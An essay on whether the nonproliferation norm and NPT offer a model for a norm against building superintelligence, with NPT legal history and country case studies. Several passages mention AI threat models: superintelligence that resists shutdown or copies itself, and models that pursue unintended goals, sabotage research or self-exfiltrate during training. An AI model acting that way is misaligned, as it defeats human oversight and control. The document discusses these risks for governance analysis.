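# The Norm Against Acquiring Nuclear Weapons as a Model for a Norm Against Building Superintelligence

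## Two nuclear norms and the idea of a superintelligence bid

Two international norms restrain what states do with nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo is the norm against using them. It developed after 1945, and the nuclear-armed states have never written it into a treaty that binds them. The nonproliferation norm is the norm against acquiring them, and for most states it has been law since 1970 through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Scientists and politicians now propose a comparable norm against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a norm would more closely resemble the nonproliferation norm, because building superintelligence is more like acquiring a nuclear weapon than using one. The taboo has the better record, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it does not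 address who may own one.

A norm is a shared standard of what states ought not to do, and it can hold with or without a treaty. Standards for the conduct of war are much older than attempts to stop a technology from spreading in peacetime, which *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) dates from the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald stresses that a norm is a belief about behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Decades without a nuclear attack could result from luck or fear, and a norm exists only if people also believe that an attack would be wrong. In a later essay, *The Great Unraveling* (2018), she adds that a breach does not by itself abolish a norm, though repeated breaches weaken it, and that scholars disagree about how many it takes to destroy one.

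### Using the bomb and having it

Tannenwald's account of the taboo starts with cases that deterrence fails to explain. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had either a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming advantage, yet it used no more nuclear weapons. It also didn't use them later in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, though neither opponent could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using its own. Argentina attacked British forces in the Falklands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. Realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests, would say that norms merely follow from these and have no effect of their own. Tannenwald replies that the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong changed what leaders took their interests to be. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* traces that belief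 to a grassroots antinuclear movement, Cold War power politics and long campaigning by states without nuclear weapons. She claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, and accepts that luck also played some part and that it is hard to establish why something did not happen. The belief is also not equally strong everywhere. Her 2018 essay cites survey experiments in which the American public showed only weak support for it.

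As this belief hardened, the arsenals grew, reaching nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. Nine states have such weapons today (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), and all of them can keep their arsenals indefinitely without violating the taboo on use. The nonproliferation norm applies earlier, when a state would gain the ability to use nuclear weapons. It is harder to police because a government can hide a weapons programme for years, while a nuclear attack on a city is obvious. A norm against acquisition therefore needs inspectors and an agreed definition of acquiring. States must also give up more under it, since they forgo the ability to use the weapons rather than only promising restraint. Many have done so anyway. Tannenwald cites the abstention of Sweden and Switzerland as one puzzle for realists,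 since both could have built the bomb and had no American guarantee to protect them.

The two norms support each other. States refrain from acquiring nuclear weapons partly because they have come to see them as illegitimate, and Tannenwald thinks that coercion and the denial of materials cannot sustain a prohibition for long without that belief. In turn, each new nuclear-armed state puts some pressure on the taboo. Tannenwald also says the nonproliferation norm's weak point is that it does not apply equally to all states. A rule against superintelligence would start out more equal because nobody has built superintelligence yet, but a freeze would still leave today's leading AI developers ahead.

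### The bid, and the threat of sabotage

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 defines superintelligence much as above, as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build them safely. This is a norm against acquisition, with conditions for lifting it. One signatory reproduces the text in the essay *The perpetual technological cage*.

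A superintelligence bid is an attempt by a state or company to build superintelligence, especially to gain a decisive lead. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider what happens when one state seeks dominance through AI. They expect rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by strikes on data centres, and they expect the prospect of sabotage to deter states from trying. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that it is already the default and that governments should make it stable.

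The word "bid" is useful because it covers the attempt to build superintelligence. A norm that forbade only the finished system would take effect too late to be enforced, as would a nonproliferation norm that forbade bombs but ignored weapons programmes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "nonproliferation" for a policy of keeping AI chips and model weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Against a rival great power, they rely on the threat of force. A norm would add a shared conviction that the bid is wrong, which Tannenwald considers indispensable.

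An agreed rule might also make the threat to stop a superintelligence bid more believable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that deterrence works only if all the governments involved believe that at least one other major power takes superintelligence seriously, that some state would escalate to stop a bid, and that the escalation would either work or end in total war. He observes that states have a mixed record of stopping even nuclear proliferators, with North Korea among the failures, and that the threshold for superintelligence is much less clear than for a bomb. He also doubts that a few months' delay, which may be all that sabotage achieves, would matter much. An agreed rule could make the threshold clearer, because every party would know in advance what its rivals would treat as a bid.

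A bid for superintelligence may be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recalls that Washington learned of the first Soviet test from weather aircraft fitted with special paper filters, which collected radioactive traces in the following days and weeks. Even then, some senior officials would not believe it. Rehman expects no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, so governments may not know that a rival has built it, and the rival may not be sure either.

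People fear a bid for two different reasons. In the MAIM argument as usually told, a state fears that its rival will succeed and then dominate it, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry about loss of control. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focuses almost entirely on loss of control. It argues that everybody dies no matter who builds superintelligence, so leaders should treat any attempt as a threat to their own lives. The two fears lead to different rules. A superintelligence that the great powers built and governed together might be acceptable if the problem is domination, but joint ownership does not help if nobody could control it.

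### Does the harm lie in building or in using?

Nuclear weapons have prompted a similar dispute. From the 1950s on, American military planners argued that a weapon's morality depends only on how it is used; on that view, the laws of war are enough. The antinuclear movement held that nuclear weapons are immoral in themselves. Tannenwald reports that a 2014 Catholic Church policy paper found even possessing them for deterrence morally problematic.

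One argument for the second position applies to superintelligence but not to nuclear weapons. Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, makes it in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument and not an agent, since it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He expects superintelligent systems to be capable of all three, so he wants states to prohibit their development outright. Unlike a warhead, an uncontrollable AI would not need anyone to give an order, so building it might already be the harmful act.

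Part of this argument holds for systems well short of superintelligence. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes what can go wrong before a company releases a model. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model in secret, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. It could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, even during training. METR also notes that a company can end the risks of public release or internal use by stopping either one, but once it has trained a model, the weights exist and remain worth stealing.

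The reply is that most of the harm will come from deployment. METR itself grants that a focus on testing before release makes sense if the danger comes mainly from malicious users or mass adoption, as it does with ordinary products. Rehman argues from history that there may be time between building and harm. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and a powerful AI might likewise have little effect until governments and firms had reorganised around it. During that time, states could agree not to use such systems against one another's power grids or nuclear command systems, while keeping the systems themselves, as they have kept their warheads. Such a norm would require less of everyone and could develop through practice, without inspectors, as the taboo did.

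All this assumes a system that does what its owner wants. If it does not, the decision to train it may be the last one about it that people actually make, and a norm about later decisions would come too late. Even for a controllable system, the line between building and using is blurred, because a company that has a model design its successor is using one system to build another, out of public view. A use norm might work well for systems that people can reliably control. But anyone who sees a real chance that they could not control a superintelligence has reason to prefer the nonproliferation norm as a model. The possibility that a single success would be decisive is another reason to prefer it.

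### How near is near

States acquire the means to build nuclear weapons gradually, which complicates a norm against acquisition much more than a norm against use. Latency means having the technology and material to build a weapon without having built one. A threshold state has such advanced latency that it could build a weapon quickly if it chose to. Breakout time is how long it takes to acquire what the norm forbids after deciding to do so. The term is misleading without a stated endpoint, since a state may have enough fissile material for a bomb long before it has a working bomb.

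### What scholars have taken from the nuclear comparison

Researchers have been studying nuclear history for lessons about AI for about a decade. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that engages seriously with a nuclear case or theory and draws a recommendation for AI from it. She found 43 such works and sorted them into four problem areas.

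Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology fall into four groups. The first covers the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the first plans for international control. The second covers international security and strategy, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The third covers international institutions and agreements, especially the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. The fourth and newest covers lessons from the domestic regulation of nuclear power about safety rules, liability and accident reporting.

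The works mostly agree on where the comparison fails. AI is a general-purpose technology that consists largely of software and changes fast, and private companies lead its development. There is also no consensus about its dangers like the one Hiroshima produced about nuclear weapons. Hatz's central finding is that the analogy is useful anyway. Scholars take from it terms for describing strategic problems, warnings about what fails, and precedents that make drastic proposals possible to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb. The differences even make the warnings more useful, because they help identify policies that succeeded with uranium but would probably fail with software.

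That defends the comparison as a way of thinking, which is a weaker claim than that copying a nuclear institution would work. Hatz collects mixed evidence on whether copying one would work. Baker, whom she cites, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on physical inputs such as chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Boudreaux and colleagues compare the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, with the NPT, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in stopping others from acquiring nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major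 powers will reach a similar bargain over AI until those powers share some idea of what stability would look like.

Hatz surveys four areas but does not consider the norm against using nuclear weapons together with the norm against acquiring them in any of the four. She treats norms chiefly as a fallback where formal verification is not possible. The "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues comes closest to combining the two norms. It would limit the spread of advanced AI, add norms for its use and share its benefits. How far such a proposal could rely on a norm against acquisition depends on how the nonproliferation norm has worked in each country. Five questions make the nuclear cases comparable with one another and with AI.

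1. What act does the norm forbid? Owning a bomb, assembling one and producing the material for one are separate acts. For AI the candidates run from releasing a system, through training it, to making any serious attempt.
2. How near to that act may a state or company come? A norm that forbids only the last step has to live with threshold states.
3. Can outsiders see a breach, and see it early enough to do something about it?
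4. What follows a breach? Other states may impose sanctions, resort to sabotage or war, or do very little.
5. How many breaches can the norm survive? The nonproliferation norm has outlived several new nuclear arsenals. A norm against superintelligence might not outlive the first successful bid.

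## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

Article II of the NPT makes the nonproliferation norm law. In it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty does not define "manufacture", so how close a state may legally come to building a bomb depends on how governments interpret that word. The states without nuclear weapons made this promise as part of a bargain, and the other articles contain its terms.

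### The bargain

The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so a country that has built weapons since then would have to give them up. The date is very hard to change because Article VIII gives each of the five a veto over amendments.

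Article I prohibits the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Article II prohibits all other parties from receiving such weapons, making or otherwise acquiring them, or seeking or receiving help in making them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may build.

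These two articles do not cover several kinds of assistance. In his treatise on the treaty's negotiating history, Shaker (2016) notes that one nuclear-weapon state may assist another, as the United States intended to keep doing for Britain. It also seems lawful for a non-nuclear-weapon state to help a nuclear-weapon state and, on a literal reading, to help another non-nuclear-weapon state that has not joined the treaty.

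In 1967 Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed that each nuclear-weapon state promise to prevent companies and individuals under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbade, because independent firms played a large part in the nuclear field. The Soviet delegate thought the existing wording was already broad enough. The American delegate answered that US law kept nuclear weapons work under government control, and Egypt did not press the proposal. Shaker adds that a state would in any case be responsible under international law for its companies' breaches.

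Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids every party to export such material, or the specialised equipment for producing it, to those states without safeguards. It does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to open their own facilities to inspection.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The right holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", and lawyers have argued over that qualification ever since. Article V added a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea governments later abandoned. Non-members could hope for some of the same cooperation. When a senator asked Secretary of State William Rogers in 1969 whether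 the treaty distinguished between states that signed and states that did not, Rogers said he did not think so. In 1968 Pakistan had proposed that governments withhold nuclear assistance from countries that had neither signed the treaty nor otherwise renounced the bomb. India and several others objected, and the proposal failed in the voting.

Article VI requires every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. India led the campaign for something stronger. Its delegate argued that the spread of weapons to new states was only a consequence of existing arsenals, and at one stage India wanted the first article to ban all states from producing nuclear weapons. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes a French objection that the treaty would merely strengthen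 the great powers' monopolies, although France and China both eventually joined. The United States and the Soviet Union replied that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should not have to wait for disarmament. The dispute continues. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful use after that year's review conference.

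Article X lets a party leave if the party itself decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain those events. North Korea is the only state that has invoked this clause. The same article required a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

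Course notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) trace Articles IV, V, VI and X to a 1960s belief that any state could deter another with a small number of nuclear weapons. If so, a country that gave up the option of having them lost a real deterrent. It could reasonably ask for technology and disarmament in exchange, and for the right to leave the treaty if it came under threat.

Scholars disagree about whether the parts of this bargain are equal. According to a book review from the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-weapon states' first drafts dealt only with nonproliferation, and Articles IV and VI came in once non-nuclear-weapon states joined the negotiations. In the reviewed book, the law professor Daniel Joyner concludes that the treaty is a contract with three equal purposes. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, disputes this in the Hudson Institute's *Misinterpreting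 the NPT*, saying that US diplomats came up with the idea of "three pillars" only in the 1980s. Ford is probably right about what the superpowers wanted. But Articles IV and VI seem to have been included to get other states to sign, and a state that feels cheated on them has less reason to keep its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### A ladder with many rungs

The negotiators knew that building a bomb takes many steps, and their drafts differed over which steps to forbid. The Soviet draft of September 1965 would have banned states without nuclear weapons from even preparing to manufacture them. The American draft, as amended in March 1966, would have banned assistance with such preparations but allowed a state to prepare on its own.

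In February 1966 Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate to the disarmament committee in Geneva, asked what "prepare" would cover. According to Shaker, she described manufacture as a long ladder with many rungs and asked on which rung it was both reasonable and feasible to put the barrier. She said that a ban on only the final act would come late in a long series of decisions. A ban on the earliest steps would mean probing what politicians were beginning to consider or what scientists were doing in laboratories, which would be difficult and which most people would regard as an undesirable intrusion. Myrdal asked whether the prohibition might focus on a step in between.

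The treaty's drafters never specified the point at which preparations become manufacture. The final text does not mention preparations, and Shaker infers that non-nuclear-weapon states may even get foreign help with work that does not amount to manufacture. Other governments tried to have particular activities declared permissible. In November 1967 Switzerland submitted an interpretation that excluded from "manufacture" mining or enriching uranium, extracting plutonium from used fuel, and producing fuel elements or heavy water, if done for civil purposes. Japan wanted similar assurances for several kinds of advanced reactor and fusion research.

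The Dutch delegate, Henri Eschauzier, went further in May 1968. In a statement reproduced in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), he said that nobody could deny a non-nuclear-weapon state knowledge, materials or equipment until it was clearly established that the state would use them for weapons.

The nearest thing to an official interpretation of "manufacture" came from William Foster, who led the American delegation and testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1968. Foster did not think a comprehensive definition was possible, but he said that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". His two examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive device.

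He also listed activities that would not in themselves violate the treaty. A state could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material for a peaceful programme under safeguards. It could develop reactors that run on plutonium, and fast breeder reactors, which produce more of it. Safeguards would help to allay suspicion about an activity but would not settle whether it was lawful.

Under Foster's test, a state does not breach the treaty by knowing how to make a bomb or being able to make one. Intention alone is not a breach either, because Article II forbids only acts. Once a state acts, however, its purpose can make an otherwise innocent activity evidence of manufacture. Dean Rusk, Secretary of State at the time, summed up the American approach by saying that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive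 the US war on Iran?*).

### What inspectors can measure

Inspectors cannot observe a state's purpose, so the safeguards system is based on nuclear material. This was partly the Americans' choice. According to a State Department negotiating history, the Soviets preferred to apply safeguards to nuclear "activities", and Foster answered that bombs could be made from the materials. If the treaty has anything like Myrdal's middle link, it is the point where a state obtains or diverts fissile material.

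A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type under the NPT, declares its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the facilities that hold them. Inspectors then check whether what they find matches the state's records. To judge how much a discrepancy matters, the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

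Detection also has to be fast, because it is of little use once the weapon exists. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within about a month for fresh material that could go directly into a weapon, and within a year for low-enriched or natural uranium, which needs much more processing. These periods are based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components, so they cover only part of breakout time and exclude the remaining work on a usable weapon.

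Early notice of new facilities also gives inspectors more time. Under the older rules, a state had to provide design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a plant. From 1992, the IAEA asked states to report as soon as they decided to build (Ford 2012, *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*). The IAEA's board may also refer a state to the Security Council if it cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, without having to show that any has.

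These safeguards work best at sites a government has declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, a report for the US Congress, notes that comprehensive agreements give the IAEA authority to look for undeclared material but only limited tools to find it. The Additional Protocol of 1997 addressed this by requiring states that adopt it to provide more information and allow access to more places, which makes a secret facility harder to hide. Adoption is voluntary, however. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but stopped applying it in 2006.

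Even with the protocol, inspectors do not check for everything Article II forbids. Weaponization includes design work, computer modelling and tests of parts that contain no nuclear material. A state could do much of this work without any nuclear material going missing from its accounts. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization".

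Joyner and Ford disagree about most of the treaty, but neither thinks that an ordinary safeguards agreement gives the IAEA general authority to investigate weapons work. Joyner argues in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) that the agency's board understood in 1995 that safeguards cover the diversion of nuclear material, not warhead research. Ford answers that the agency must be able to ask about undeclared material, and that the Security Council can give it wider powers in a particular case, as it did with Iran. A reply from the Belfer Center calls Joyner's claim that the IAEA exceeded its mandate dangerous, because it could give an excuse to states that do not want to enforce the rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that the IAEA can request access to a site with no known link to nuclear material, but that member states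 disagree about how far that right goes. The board is more likely to approve a special inspection when the site's link to nuclear material is close.

The treaty also has no procedure for deciding whether a member has violated Article II, and the IAEA rules only on compliance with safeguards agreements. Governments have worked around this by treating a safeguards violation as grounds for action in the Security Council. This approach works when a state hides uranium, but much less well when it hides weapon blueprints.

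### Two readings of "manufacture"

Joyner (2011), in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA*, argues for a narrow reading of Article II. He starts from the dictionary definition of "manufacture", which is making goods from raw materials, and takes the article to cover the physical construction of a nuclear device or, at the broadest, of its component parts. He thinks the negotiating history confirms this, because the drafters considered the phrase "prepare for the manufacture", which would have covered research and design, and left it out. He also points to practice, since Japan and Germany know how to build a bomb and nobody accuses them of breaching the treaty for that reason.

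His best argument is that it is hard to prove a state is working towards a weapon. Other governments have to infer what the state means to do in future, and domestic courts seldom convict anyone on that basis. Unless the state is actually building a bomb, the evidence will nearly always also fit a state that wants the option of a bomb but hasn't decided to build one. If a rule depended on guessing which was true, powerful states would be tempted to guess against their enemies.

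The broad reading follows Foster. The State Department published the fullest official version, which Ford quotes, in 2005. Under this reading, "manufacture" covers more than final assembly, there is no bright line, and governments should judge an activity's purpose from all the facts. Warning signs include undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies, security beyond what a civil plant needs, a pattern of deceiving inspectors, and a programme that makes little sense for producing energy but a lot for producing weapons. Tests of a bomb's non-nuclear components would be more direct evidence.

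The strongest argument for this view is Myrdal's original worry that banning only the final act comes too late. Foster also gave his explanation before the Senate approved the treaty, so it is hard to dismiss as a later invention. The Japanese and German examples support Joyner's argument less than he suggests, because both countries would also pass a purpose test as long as there is no evidence that their work is for a weapon.

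The two sides are closer on physical objects than their rhetoric suggests. Joyner allows that components might count, and both of Foster's examples were things someone has to build. They mainly disagree about design, modelling and experiments, the steps that material accounting is least likely to detect.

| Activity | Joyner's narrow reading | Broad reading (Foster, State Department) | Can material accounting catch it? |
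|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium for civil use under safeguards | Lawful | Lawful in itself | Yes, if material goes missing |
| Designing and modelling a weapon | Lawful | Evidence of breach if the purpose is a weapon | No, if the work uses no nuclear material |
| Making components useful only in a weapon | Perhaps a breach | Evidence of breach | Only if they contain nuclear material |
| Building a nuclear weapon | Breach | Breach | Through the missing material |

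The broad reading better describes what the United States meant by Article II, but it is harder to show that everybody else agreed to it. Ford wrote in 2012 that no other government had ever set out the standard it applies. A norm is weaker when one great power interprets it case by case than when its members can predict how it will be applied.

### What legal latency bought, and what it cost

Leaving latency legal made the treaty acceptable to industrial countries. A ban on enrichment or on extracting plutonium would have threatened the civil programmes that Switzerland and Japan were trying to protect, and such states were the most able to build a bomb without help. Leaving latency legal also made compliance easier to verify, because inspectors can weigh plutonium. A ban on research or ambition would have required the kind of intrusion that Myrdal thought nobody would tolerate.

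Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than officials expected at the time. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, cites President Kennedy's warning that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Dozens have since become capable of building or acquiring them, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and domestic politics also held states back, but it allowed them to forgo nuclear weapons without giving up nuclear power.

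The drawback is that a state can do much of the slow work toward a weapon in the open. Sokolski complains in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's Untapped Potential to Prevent Proliferation* that the treaty, as governments currently interpret it, hardly deserves support as a nonproliferation measure. Nuclear Policy 101 describes a permissive practice in which an activity passes as safe if it is non-explosive, is declared peaceful, has some conceivable civilian use, and is open to international inspection. Holding a large stock of enriched uranium can meet all of these conditions. The state can then withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice under Article X and keep what it has learned. Inspection would give the other members some warning, but they would still have to agree on how to respond.

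Proposals to verify an AI treaty by counting chips would copy the IAEA's method, and Vermeer finds that effective controls on technology tend to focus on physical assets. But a chip count could miss research on better training methods, much as the IAEA's method misses warhead design. Egypt's question about private companies would also matter more for AI, because private companies lead the field. Foster's test would be hard to apply because it relies on components that are useful only in a weapon, and nearly everything needed to attempt superintelligence also has ordinary commercial uses. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely more on judging purpose, and governments have never agreed on a common standard for that, even for nuclear weapons.

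## States that stopped short of the bomb or gave it up

In February 1963 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a secret study of which countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He named eight: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon after, because the cost might fall by 50 to 80 percent. Kennedy's public warning a month later drew on this study, according to a review of declassified documents that Carl Robichaud, a nuclear security grantmaker, quotes in Asterisk magazine.

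McNamara was right about half of the countries on his list. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel secretly built one in 1967, India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and South Africa later built a small arsenal. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on his list, also built them.

The difference between the 15 to 25 nuclear states in Kennedy's warning and today's nine is a poor measure of what the nonproliferation norm achieved, because the forecasts were unreliable. Robichaud thinks many forecasters took the barriers to be technological when they were political. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make nuclear weapons had so far done so, but he was generalising from three countries. However, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), reviewing Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping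 the Bomb*, quote his finding that intelligence analysts under Kennedy were "relatively sanguine" about how far the bomb would spread.

Rostow (1964), an official at the time, offered a better approach in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, which described the decision to build a bomb as a political and military calculation that each government makes at the highest level. He wanted Washington to find out what drove the calculation in each country and address those factors directly. Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa all had serious programmes, and their governments' calculations led to different results.

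### Sweden

Sweden's military research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, at first to learn how to protect against them. The country had its own uranium and planned reactors that could run on it without enrichment, which would supply both electricity and plutonium with no foreign conditions attached. In 1954 the commander-in-chief publicly called for a Swedish bomb. In a May 1957 memorandum, which the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann quotes in Saunders and colleagues, the CIA expected Sweden to start producing weapons around 1961, once its reactors had yielded enough plutonium. Swedish scientists got a long way with design work, but the country never built a plant to separate plutonium in quantity and never assembled a weapon.

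The main obstacle to a Swedish bomb was a quarrel inside the governing Social Democratic party. Its women's federation and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed the bomb, while other leading members sided with the military. Prime Minister Tage Erlander avoided a split by postponing the decision and letting research continue. The delay helped the opponents. Public opinion, divided in the late 1950s, turned against a bomb, and officers began to see how much conventional equipment they would have to give up to pay for one. Meanwhile, the United States offered reactor fuel for peaceful use on attractive terms, which weakened the economic case for Sweden to produce its own. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended the remaining weapons research over the next few years.

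Of the four countries, Sweden offers the best evidence for the norm. Swedes debated the bomb in public, and no foreign government could order them to stop. Alva Myrdal, who asked in Geneva which step in making a weapon the barrier should block, came from a country that had itself taken several of those steps. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that Sweden, though it had no American guarantee, expected help. Its officers planned on the assumption that the West would step in if the Soviet Union attacked.

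### Taiwan

Taiwan, under Chiang Kai-shek, started a nuclear weapons programme after China's 1964 nuclear test. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion, and its scientists worked on a small laboratory for separating plutonium. Taiwan began running the reactor in 1973, three years after it ratified the NPT and promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons.

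The United States stopped Taiwan's programme twice. In 1976 and 1977, after inspections and intelligence had raised suspicions, it obtained a promise that Taiwan would not separate plutonium and then insisted that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan complied but secretly resumed some of the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of the work. The United States demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, and Taiwan did so that year.

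Taiwan had little choice but to give up its nuclear weapons programme. It bought most of its arms from the United States, which also supplied the fuel for its power stations, at a time when most other governments were breaking off diplomatic relations with it. Inspectors visited the reactor under the NPT, but Taiwan ended the programme only after an informer had exposed it and the United States had issued an ultimatum.

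### South Korea, then and now

South Korea sought nuclear weapons because it doubted the American commitment to its defence. In 1969 President Nixon told Asian allies to do more for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American divisions in Korea. President Park Chung-hee set up a secret nuclear weapons project and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. Washington intervened before South Korea had either the plant or a bomb. American officials threatened to block financing for a power reactor and warned Seoul that the whole security relationship was at risk. They also put pressure on France. According to Saunders and colleagues, one American worry was that a South Korean bomb would lead Moscow or Beijing to give nuclear weapons to North Korea.

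South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, dropped the French contract early in 1976 and suspended the weapons project by the end of that year. Some interest continued after that. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, both without telling the IAEA.

In a poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2022, 71 per cent of South Koreans favoured a national nuclear arsenal, and later surveys have also found large majorities in favour. But when Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and other specialists for a 2024 report, only about a third were in favour. Poll questions that do not mention sanctions or the loss of the US alliance probably measure fear of North Korea more than willingness to accept those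 consequences.

South Korea's government is seeking more freedom to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes, rather than a bomb. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* explains that South Korea needs American consent to do either with material covered by the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement, and that it wants the agreement revised. An American official said in October 2026 that he saw room for cooperation but that many issues remained. The NPT would allow both activities under safeguards, but both would shorten the time South Korea needed to obtain material for a weapon.

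South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines. The United States approved the plan in a joint fact sheet of November 2025. Park (2026) reports in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* that the two governments opened formal negotiations on 2 June 2026. In September South Korea notified the IAEA that it wanted to discuss an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which lets a state take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a non-explosive military use. But by late October the security talks were on hold with no second round scheduled, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

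American leverage over Seoul is weaker than it was in 1976. Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, quotes an American official who said the United States needs South Korean companies to expand its own nuclear power. Kim (2026), in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington’s Nuclear Rules*, accepts that the old restrictions answered real proliferation risks but argues that both the country and the fuel market have changed. A Korea Times editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), complains that Washington is willing to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. Making that exception would make it harder for Washington to refuse South Korea.

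### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their soil.) South Africa enriched its own uranium and had six finished weapons by the end of the 1980s.

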